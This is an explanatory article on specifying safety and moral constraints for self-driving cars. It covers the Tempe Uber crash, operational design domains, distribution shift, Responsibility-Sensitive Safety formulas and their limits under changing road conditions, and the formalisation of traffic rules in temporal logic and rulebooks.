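# Specifying safety and moral constraints for self-driving cars when conditions change

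## What does it mean to specify safe and moral driving in advance?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without a human driver, while it is active. A human driver has a licence, some knowledge of traffic law and a good deal of judgement that nobody has written down, but an ADS has only what its developers programmed and what its software learned from data. Its developers therefore have to decide in advance what the car must do, must not do and should aim for. A specification is a precise statement of any of these.

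Part of this work is moral because driving distributes risk among people. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, observes that a car's position in its lane and the room it leaves beside a pedestrian both carry some risk of a crash. Human drivers make such choices by instinct, whereas programmers may make them years before a crash. Any imbalance in the risk then leads to a difference in the number of people hurt.

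### One crossing at night

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk, when a test vehicle controlled by Uber's ADS struck and killed her at about 39 mph. The human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the software's records.

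*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing, or perception, turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. Prediction then gives each object one or more likely paths. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, and acting turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking.

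In Tempe the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next three seconds the label switched several times between vehicle and "other", then changed to bicycle. With each new label the prediction software discarded her tracking history, so it kept treating her as either stationary or travelling along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds the planner set a course around her. At 1.2 seconds the software placed her fully in the car's path, too late to steer around her. The planner then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². If braking within the system's limits could not prevent a collision, the design did not call for hard braking just to reduce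 the force of impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and by simple arithmetic, a car at 45 mph that builds up its braking within Uber's limits stops in roughly 140 feet. The failure occurred in the steps between detecting something and treating it as a person who was crossing.

A safety requirement could have applied to any stage of the car's software. A perception requirement could set the distance within which the car must detect every person-sized object. A prediction requirement could be to treat anyone beside the road as someone who may step into it, and a planning requirement could be to brake fully even when a crash is unavoidable. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake up to the software's limit to make a collision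 less severe.

### What a specification can contain

Those requirements all specify behaviour, but people also try to specify outcomes and processes. An outcome specification requires a result, such as nobody getting hurt or the fleet injuring fewer people per million miles than human drivers do. The public cares about results, but a car cannot check them before it acts. The software can check a behaviour specification, such as a minimum following distance, at every instant, but a car can still hurt someone while obeying it. A process specification sets out how the developer must look for hazards, test for them and repair what it finds. For example, the NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system for its testing programme.

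In *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, Blumenthal sorts the ways of judging safety into measurement, processes and thresholds, and calls measurement the gold standard "but elusive". Past harm is the most direct evidence about outcomes, but a new system has little of this evidence. This is one reason advance specifications rely so heavily on requirements for behaviour and process.

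Requirements also differ in whether anything can outweigh them. A hard constraint is a requirement that no gain elsewhere may outweigh. An objective function scores each possible action so that the planner can choose the best one, and everything in it is open to trade. In its simplest form the score of an action *a* is the sum, over the bad events that might follow, of each event's probability times its magnitude:

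$$R(a)=\sum_i p_i(a)\,m_i$$

Goodall takes an example from a Google patent in which a car waits behind a truck that hides the traffic light and could change lanes for a better view. The inventors give a collision with an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the present camera view also has a penalty of 1. If the car has a right turn planned, interference with its route has a penalty of 50, several times all the crash penalties combined. Goodall warns that the numbers are only illustrative, but under this method, whether a detour can outweigh the risk to a pedestrian depends entirely on the numbers people assign.

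A hard constraint prevents such trades. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a technology that halves total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. A function that counts only total deaths would rate this technology as an improvement, but a constraint on harm to pedestrians would rule it out. They would define safety as satisfying a set of constraints, including sufficiently low overall risk. Constraints can also cause harm. Uber's hard limit on braking, for example, prevented the car from braking as strongly as it mechanically could.

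### The operational design domain

Engineers design an automated driving system (ADS) for a specific set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). No developer promises safe driving everywhere. Under SAE J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, an ODD can include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as features of the traffic or roadway. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes the ODD as a foundation for design and verification and a key instrument in several regulatory frameworks.

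Uber's test cars could engage the automated driving system only on routes the company had mapped. Uber also limited testing to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed any lighting. The Tempe crash happened within all these limits. An operational design domain restricts the conditions in which the system drives, but many different events can still occur under those conditions.

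Engineers also cannot completely write down the bounds of a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) uses a single intersection as an example. Engineers can list its lanes, signs, road users, weather and lighting, and then the colour and texture of every surface, but at the level of individual pixels the combinations are practically infinite. An ODD is therefore always a coarse description. The car must also notice when it has left its ODD, a duty that older safety standards could leave to a human operator. Koopman and Widen consider noticing the exit harder than stopping safely, since the software may have no internal feature for the condition that has changed.

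### How conditions shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was designed, trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Let *x* be the input and *y* the correct answer, which may be an object's class or the right response. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines shift as any change in their joint distribution, $P_{old}(x,y)\neq P_{new}(x,y)$. Three kinds of shift matter for driving.

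The inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same. Snow covers lane markings and whitens the scene, but the car should still recognize a pedestrian as a pedestrian. Statisticians call this covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y|x)$ does not. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, produced a crude version of it in a driving simulator. They added a constant to every pixel value (on a 0 to 255 scale) and compared a neural network's steering with reference steering. With 80 added, the network could barely follow the reference, and with 120 added, it clearly was no longer steering. The test used recorded images, so a bad steering command didn't change the next frame as it would on a road.

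The frequency of familiar scenes may change too. If a fleet that has driven mostly by day starts driving more at night, each night scene looks like the night scenes in the training data, but there are more of them. The strict statistical form of this is prior probability shift, in which $P(y)$ changes while $P(x|y)$ stays fixed. For example, cyclists might become a larger share of road users but look the same as before. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that covariate shift and prior probability shift are both fairly tractable mathematically, because one conditional distribution stays fixed in each.

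In concept shift, the right response to the same input changes. A green light normally means go, but not when a police officer in the junction holds up a hand. The officer's signal changes $P(y|x)$ for software that detects only the light, but not for software that also detects the officer and has learned what the gesture means. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what the designers included in *x*. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any system that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer.

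Designers can foresee some rare events. Koopman and Widen give the example of a sudden torrent on a day with a sunny forecast, which is unexpected when it comes but which designers can plan for years ahead. A situation that designers never considered can also become an everyday one. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody foresaw electric scooters when assembling many of the datasets for object detection, so a network trained on those data would generally label the rider a pedestrian. Scooters then became common. Some people may also foresee a situation that others miss. Four signs in the Tempe median prohibited pedestrians from crossing, so somebody had expected them to try, but Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB's findings as quoted by Fortune (2019).

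### Worst-case and average-case claims

Developers who say that a car is safe may mean either of two quite different things. Write $L(s)$ for the loss when the car meets situation *s*. A worst-case guarantee covers every situation in an admitted set *A*:

$$L(s)\leq \ell \quad \text{for every } s \in A$$

An average-case claim concerns the expected loss when situations arrive with the frequencies of some distribution *D*:

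$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}[L(s)]\leq \bar{\ell}$$

The guarantee depends on *A*, the assumptions about how hard other cars brake, how fast people walk and how well the sensors work. As long as those assumptions are true, it holds no matter how often each situation occurs. If a real situation breaks one of them, the guarantee no longer applies, and the car may do well or badly.

The average-case claim needs no such list, but it depends on *D*. Suppose a fleet has 1 injury crash per million miles by day and 4 by night (the figures are invented). The average is 1.3 if a tenth of its miles are at night and 2.5 if half are, even though the software and the roads are the same. An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Standard tests of perception often weigh a missed object far away the same as one directly ahead, as Abrecht and colleagues note, and a rare event with severe consequences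 can affect safety as much as a frequent mild one.

### Omission, misperception and conflict

A car may do the wrong thing because its specification omitted the case, because it misperceived a scene that the specification covered, or because two requirements conflicted. ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without any component fault, makes a similar distinction between the first two causes, separating insufficiency of specification from insufficiency of performance.

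The Tempe crash involved an omission, a misperception and a conflict between requirements. Uber's software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. This omission was only partial, because the software could still predict a crossing from a person's movement as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It never classified the victim as one, which was a misperception. The one-second delay came from a conflict between braking for real hazards and not braking for imaginary ones. These problems need different remedies. More rules may fix an omission, but no rule helps a car that mistakes a person for a vehicle, and resolving a conflict requires deciding which requirement takes priority.

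Omission and misperception are harder to distinguish in learned software. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that fails to recognise a new type of stop sign because its training data contained nothing similar. The rule "stop at stop signs" covers this case, so the failure is a misperception. But a neural network's training data are also part of its specification, and they didn't include the sign, so the failure is also an omission.

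### The main positions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want provable safety guarantees because, they argue, test mileage alone can never establish that a car is safe enough. A car that averages one accident every *N* hours has at least a 13% chance of having none in *N* hours of testing. To support a claim of one death per billion hours, a fleet would have to drive some 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. The researchers concede that absolute safety is impossible, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision.

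Goodall prefers optimising risk to following fixed rules, because rules can conflict and leave a car with no permitted action, or make it do something reckless. A car programmed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a collision with another vehicle, when braking would have made the crash much milder. Calculating risk always yields a recommendation, which investigators can trace afterwards. But it requires the probabilities and magnitudes of possible outcomes, and both can be wrong when conditions change.

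Others doubt that anyone can fix the right outcomes beforehand. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) starts from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The puzzle offers one choice with certain results, whereas a car makes a long sequence of choices from incomplete information, and an engineer may be unable to know the best one in advance. Training the car doesn't solve this, because somebody must first define success: "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." Roff's argument applies most strongly to attempts to specify moral outcomes. A rule about following distance is much easier to specify, because people need to agree only on the distance and on what they may assume about the car in front.

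## Can safe driving be reduced to formulas with a proof?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts with a rule about following distance and builds further rules on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted a definition of careful driving that software could check at every instant. They based it on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS defines "reasonable" numerically in advance, whereas courts decide what it means case by case, usually after somebody has been hurt.

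The formulas express five duties. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when it has not been given. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

These duties also determine what each car may expect from the others. A driver who allowed for everything neighbouring cars could physically do could never use a motorway, since any of them might swerve at any moment. Under RSS, each car stays within stated bounds and assumes that the others do too. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, likens these bounds to a contract, because the safety proof for one car assumes that the others honour it. If a crash still happens, whoever broke the contract is responsible. The promise that an RSS car never causes a collision therefore means only that it will not be responsible for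 one, and Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect zero accidents while human drivers share the road.

### The safe following distance

Take two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction. In the worst case that RSS admits, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions permit. The rear car needs some time to respond and happens to be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at no less than a stated rate until it stops. The two cars will not touch if the gap between them is at least

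$$d=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $d$ is the smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
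- $b_{min}$ is the lowest rate at which the rear car brakes after that.
- $b_{max}$ is the highest rate at which the front car brakes.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

For example, suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.9 m before it brakes and 87.8 m while braking. The front car stops in 39.1 m. The safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's, about 62 m. A driver following the common two-second rule would leave 50 m.

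The safe following distance varies considerably with the inputs. Hasuo quotes published values with the same braking rates but a response time of 0.3 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², which give about 50 m. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) cites an average response time of 0.83 s from road tests in California, which would raise the distance from 62 m to about 77 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 101 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally if every car treated the one ahead as stationary.

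### From one braking manoeuvre to a whole drive

A formula for one emergency does not show that a car is safe over a lifetime of driving, so RSS adds a required behaviour called the proper response. The situation counts as dangerous as soon as the gap falls below *d*. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must afterwards brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped.

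The proof is by induction. Suppose the gap is safe at some moment. If it stays safe, the cars cannot collide, because they would have to come closer than *d* first. If it shrinks to *d*, the rear car immediately begins the proper response, and *d* is defined to be long enough for the manoeuvre to end without contact. The manoeuvre ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car stopped. A stopped car sets off only when the gap is safe, so the next stretch of driving also starts from a safe gap, and the same reasoning applies. Proving that one braking manoeuvre is safe is therefore enough to cover a drive of any length.

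Cars collide only if they are close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. This distance must leave a small gap even if both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the distance that became unsafe last determines who must respond. If a car drifts over from the next lane, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the drifting car must stop drifting. If it carries on, the other car must brake or swerve, provided it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else.

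Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose these definitions so that a car can work out its duty to each neighbouring car separately and then obey the strictest limit. For example, they left out any duty to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind, because it could clash with the duty to brake for the car ahead. Duties in traffic law do clash, which is why other researchers rank them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a road with several parallel lanes if every car responds properly.

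Computers have checked part of this reasoning. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the lengthways rules in the language of KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems, and proves that cars that follow them do not collide. It also compiles the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Monitors derived from the model measure how closely a simulated car follows the model and report any counterexample.

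### When the rear car is on ice

If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car still has grip, the formula gives a safe distance of about 149 m. If the rear car's software still uses the dry-road value and keeps a distance of 62 m, then in the worst case the car hits the stationary front car at about 19 m/s, or 67 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, which it cannot do on the ice.

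Most of the extra distance is needed because the two cars have different grip. If both could brake only at 2 m/s², the safe distance would be about 32 m, because the front car would also take much longer to stop. A car that calculates its distance from the average condition of the road could therefore get it badly wrong. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a snowy road on which the lead car brakes in a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

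Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected wet roads, ice and snow to need different parameters, and wanted regulators to set the values. Koopman and colleagues asked what a car would have to know to use them. Intel, which was promoting RSS together with Mobileye, paid for their analysis and employed one of them, Weast. Braking depends on friction, which is a property of the tyres and the road surface together, and some materials have a friction coefficient above 1. A strict proof can therefore assume a limit on how hard the front car brakes only if there are restrictions on which tyres people may fit. Owners also upgrade their brakes. The following car's brakes can overheat, wear down or get splashed in a puddle, and in a bend its tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, leaving less for braking.

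Slopes have a larger effect than one might expect. On a downhill road at angle *θ*, with friction coefficient *μ* and gravity *g*, the strongest possible braking is

$$b=g(\mu\cos\theta-\sin\theta)$$

With a friction coefficient of 0.1, roughly that of ice, a car can brake at about 1 m/s² on a flat road and about 0.4 m/s² on a 6% downhill grade. On a 10% downhill grade, it cannot slow down at all.

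Measurement is another difficulty, because any run of sensor readings might, with some small probability, be wildly wrong. Averaging over many readings reduces that probability, but a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second may not have time to collect enough. Koopman and colleagues also list events that break the assumptions. A boulder may fall on the road and stop the lead car faster than any brakes could, or the lead car may swerve aside and reveal a much slower one close in front. A lorry may also spill its load, such as a cargo of slime eels.

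Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. The formula compares the positions of the cars once both have stopped, which is enough as long as the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Hasuo calls this condition crucial to the proof. But an automated car with good brakes may well be following a lorry with poor ones, and then the two can collide while both are still braking, even though the car's calculated stopping point lies behind the lorry's. Suppose the car approaches at 35 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the lorry is doing 25 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the earlier response time and acceleration, the original formula gives a safe distance of 23 m. The car actually needs nearly 29 m, because the gap is smallest when the two speeds are equal. The correction by Koopman and colleagues adds up the closing distance until that moment.

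### Safety against usefulness

A car could deal with uncertainty by always assuming the worst conditions, but in good weather it would then keep a following distance that no other road user would tolerate. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distance needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 to 1 *g* (where *g* is the acceleration of gravity) and the front car at 0.7 to 1 *g*, the rear car needs about 41 m. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 *g*, it needs 695 m.

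They use the word permissiveness for how freely a system can operate without violating its safety constraints. To recover some of it, they propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small micro-ODDs, each with tight bounds on grip, slope and other conditions. One micro-ODD might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a steep road with ice. Engineers can prove a safe distance for each micro-ODD, and the car switches between them as conditions change. The car can also switch based on what it expects to happen. If a ball rolls into the street, a child is likely to run after it, so the car switches to a micro-ODD with very low speeds before a child appears.

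The proof then holds inside each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right one. A car that selects the dry region on an icy bridge is in the same position as the car that kept 62 m. Koopman and colleagues consider the separation useful because engineers can test each region physically and be cautious in regions they have not yet studied, though they accept that it can look like shuffling the uncertainty around. They left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

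### Who decides what is reasonable to expect?

The bounds on other people's behaviour are partly a social choice, which each carmaker could make differently. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, addressed this in IEEE 2846. The standard defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", according to the working group's overview of the draft, published by IEEE (2022).

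The standard lists what a developer must make assumptions about in each of a set of common situations. When the car follows another vehicle, the developer must assume a maximum for that vehicle's braking. When the car passes a pedestrian, the developer must set maximums for the pedestrian's acceleration, reaction time and sideways speed. Foreseeable behaviour includes some unlawful behaviour, since the crossing scenario covers people who walk against the signal and the junction scenarios cover drivers who ignore the right of way.

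The overview gives symbols for these maxima but no values. The working group found only two assumptions of this kind in existing regulation. German rules allow the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and UN rules for automated lane keeping class any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure instead of 8 m/s² increases the distance in the dry-road example from 62 m to 69 m.

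Pedestrians' speeds are harder to bound. In the 30 documents the group reviewed, average speeds at crossings were around 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but the maximum was 12.4 m/s, for someone running across a junction, which is about as fast as the fastest sprinters. A person three metres from the car's path would enter it after about two seconds at a walk and after a quarter of a second at the maximum speed, so a car designed for the maximum would have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

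IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022, remains the active edition, and IEEE (2022) lists no project to revise it. An amendment, 2846a, adds scenarios and road users. In May 2026 IEEE (2026) was selling the approved draft and planned to issue the formal version that summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321, provides methods the original lacked for choosing values, updating them as a situation unfolds and validating the choice. IEEE 2846 does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A developer can therefore comply fully and still field a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle.

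### Checking each plan while driving

RSS needs a separate rule for each type of encounter. Reachability analysis works on the actual scene instead. For every other road user *i* and every future time *t*, the software computes the set $O_i(t)$ of all the places that this road user could occupy, given bounds on their behaviour. It also computes the space $E(t)$ that the car itself would occupy if it followed its plan, with a margin for disturbances. The plan is safe if the two never overlap:

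$$E(t)\cap O_i(t)=\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } t$$

The sets grow fast. A car at 10 m/s that may accelerate at 4 m/s² or brake at 8 m/s² will be between 6 and 12 m further on after one second, and between 6 and 28 m further on after two. Without limits on what others may do, the sets would soon cover the whole road and no plan would pass. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, therefore limit their guarantee to the uncertainties and behaviours they modelled. They showed in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University that the method was practical. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out that Althoff's calculations, like RSS, exclude behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame.

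A car that verifies its plans also needs something safe to do when a plan fails the check. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, therefore pair verification with fallback trajectories. An ordinary planner proposes a path. The safety layer computes everything other road users could do within traffic law, and looks for a fallback that branches off the proposed path and brings the car safely to a stop. The car follows the proposed path only if both its first stretch and the fallback pass the check. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it verified a moment earlier. As in RSS, the car therefore starts each step with a safe response available.

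The team tested the layer on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users, so the safety did not come from the planner. Other engineers place similar layers over driving systems trained by machine learning. Althoff also reported in a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2020) that the team's layer did not make the car drive any worse in the simulations. The results are encouraging, but recorded scenarios are not enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the method could drastically reduce accidents. Finding out how often real traffic leaves the computed sets would require measurements over many miles.

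The main restriction is that the proof covers only lawful behaviour. The woman in Tempe was crossing where signs prohibited it, so a verifier that strictly assumed lawful behaviour need not have accounted for her. A developer can include such crossings in the set of behaviours, but the car will then stop more often. Including them would not have been enough in Tempe, because the software took her for a vehicle and a verifier would therefore have computed where a vehicle could go.

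Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, include measurement uncertainty in the calculation. This can allow for half a metre of error in someone's position, for example, but not for a person in plain view whom the sensors missed.

### RSS as a reference for testing

Much recent work uses RSS to judge how safe a situation is. Researchers who test driving software in simulation often train the surrounding cars to provoke crashes, but many of the resulting crashes would be unavoidable for any driver. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for crashes that good driving could have prevented. They consider the RSS distances too conservative for this, since RSS flags many situations that a car could still escape.

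They therefore removed the safety margins from the formula. Their version assumes that there is no response time or acceleration and that both cars brake as hard as physics permits. For two cars at 25 m/s, with braking limits of 7 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the required distance is under 6 m, compared with 62 m in the earlier example. RSS classes distances between those two figures as dangerous, but an ideal driver could still avoid a crash. The method also accounts for the car's room to steer, and it trains the surrounding traffic to create situations that an ideal driver could survive but the driving software does not. In tests in the SafeBench simulator, collision rates were 6.2 percentage points higher, and driving software that then trained on these situations crashed less often.

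RSS is deliberately conservative because it is meant to guarantee safety, but this makes it a poor guide to what is physically possible and a problem for people who want to use the formula to control a car. Lin and colleagues review several variants meant to make RSS less cautious, one of which replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration a moment earlier. Their own extension deals with merging, for which they find the original rules rudimentary. It cut merging time by 73.5% in simulation. A variant that shortens the required distance by assuming something milder than the worst case no longer guarantees safety in cases between that assumption and the worst case.

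### Can a car check its own assumptions?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as a white-box model, whose parameters regulators can see and debate. This suggests a reply to the icy-road example. Every safety method makes assumptions, but those of RSS are written down, so engineers can monitor them, correct a wrong value and find out after a crash which assumption failed. The strength of this reply depends on the parameter.

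It works well for response time, which a car can measure in itself. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied cars that send part of their computing to a remote server over a wireless link, which adds a variable delay. Their software recalculates the RSS distance with the longer response time. As an illustration, if the response time is 0.5 s on board and 0.8 s through the server, and switching back takes 0.05 s, the car in the dry-road example needs 76 m while it uses the server and 64 m if it has to switch back first. Between 64 and 76 m it is in what they call a guarded state, in which it keeps using the server but gets its own planner ready. Below 64 m it switches back and brakes. They report safer behaviour than with existing methods in simulation, and a proof of concept in a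 real test car.

The car's own braking ability is harder to check. Koopman and colleagues suggest applying the brakes occasionally to check that they still work as expected, but this measures only the grip under the tyres at that moment, not the grip on the bridge ahead. The front car's maximum braking is harder still to check, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the rear car cannot know it. A regulator can fix a value for *b*<sub>max</sub>, which settles who is responsible if the front car exceeds it, but this does not change how hard the front car can actually brake. It is also impossible to monitor assumptions that nobody has identified.

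Even a correct update may come too late. The induction assumes that the rear car starts its proper response when the gap shrinks to the safe distance. When a car following at 62 m detects ice under its wheels, the safe distance jumps to 149 m. The gap is then already 87 m too short, and the proof does not cover that starting point. If the car slows to 23 m/s while the one in front stays at 25 m/s, the safe distance falls to about 123 m, but opening the gap that far takes about 30 seconds. During that time, RSS cannot rule out a crash if the front car brakes hard. Koopman and colleagues therefore want cars to slow down before they reach a bridge in near-freezing weather, based on the map and the temperature, without waiting to detect ice.

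## Can traffic law and conflicting duties be written down and ranked?

The duties in RSS do not conflict because its designers left out any that might. Developers cannot remove conflicting rules from traffic law. Legislators wrote it for human readers, courts have interpreted it case by case, and two of its rules can require opposite actions from the same car. A specification based on traffic law therefore needs a precise version of each rule and an order of priority for when a car cannot follow them all.

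### From a legal rule to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) translated German motorway rules into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. For each rule, they collected the statutes, court decisions and legal advice, then restated the rule in exact ordinary language that lawyers could check. They turned its terms into yes-or-no tests on positions and speeds, such as whether two vehicles share a lane, and joined the tests into a formula.

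Their rule on following distance, slightly simplified, is

$$G\big(\text{same lane}\wedge\text{in front}\wedge\neg\,\text{recent cut-in}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{gap}>d\big)$$

*G* means "at every moment", and *d* is the safe distance. A cut-in counts as recent for three seconds, so a driver has that long to restore the gap. Some temporal logics can order events but cannot express a duration like this one, whereas metric temporal logic, which the team used, and signal temporal logic can do both.

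A formula of this kind is either true or false, but a planner that has to choose between two bad plans needs to know how badly each one breaks the rule. Signal temporal logic provides a number for this, called robustness. For the rule "always keep at least the safe distance", robustness is the smallest margin over time:

$$\eta=\min_t\,(g_t-d_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gap and $d_t$ is the safe distance at time *t*. A positive score means the car kept the rule with room to spare, and a negative score means it broke the rule by that amount. For a rule that something must happen eventually, the score is the largest margin, because the condition only has to be met once.

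Two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, with the dry-road values from the RSS example. The front car slows to 24 m/s and then to 22 m/s, and the rear car brakes to 22 m/s only in the last second.

| Time | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 70.0 m | 61.6 m | +8.4 m |
| 1 s | 69.5 m | 64.7 m | +4.8 m |
| 2 s | 67.5 m | 70.4 m | −2.9 m |
| 3 s | 66.0 m | 50.2 m | +15.8 m |

The robustness score is −2.9 m. The rear car broke the safe-distance rule at two seconds, although the gap was smaller a second later, because the safe distance depends on both cars' speeds. The score would be the same if the shortfall had lasted a minute, so Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, propose a score that combines the size of a violation with its timing.

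### How well human drivers keep the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas against more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. About 37% of the vehicles broke the safe-distance rule and 22% broke the speed rule. About 5% braked abruptly without a reason, and fewer than 1% overtook illegally on the right. Although each recording lasts only several seconds, 63% of the vehicles broke at least one rule. The rates for the separate rules add up to about 65%, so very few vehicles broke more than one. No vehicle broke the rules on reversing or on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles, but the recordings contained no situation that tested those rules.

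These rates depend on the numbers used to define the terms. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 s and almost equal braking for both cars (10 and 10.5 m/s²). With those values, two cars at 25 m/s need a gap of only 9 m, compared with 62 m in the RSS example. With the RSS values, the share of drivers who failed to keep a safe distance would probably have been much higher.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022), a later study of junctions, required a car at a stop sign to stand still in front of the line for three seconds. It found that about 90% of recorded vehicles kept this rule. Most of the others rolled slowly over the line or stopped slightly beyond it. A car that follows such formulas literally will drive differently from the people around it, though the motorway team expects the car's faster reactions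 to let it keep the rules without holding up traffic.

### Rulebooks

Engineers at nuTonomy, a company that developed self-driving cars, designed a format for specifying what a car should do when it has to break a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule could multiply the time the car spent above the limit by the most it exceeded the limit, and a rule against harming people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No outcome is completely forbidden, because the car must still choose when every option is terrible.

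A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less:

$$x\lesssim y\iff\forall r:\;r(x)>r(y)\Rightarrow\exists\,r'>r:\;r'(x)<r'(y)$$

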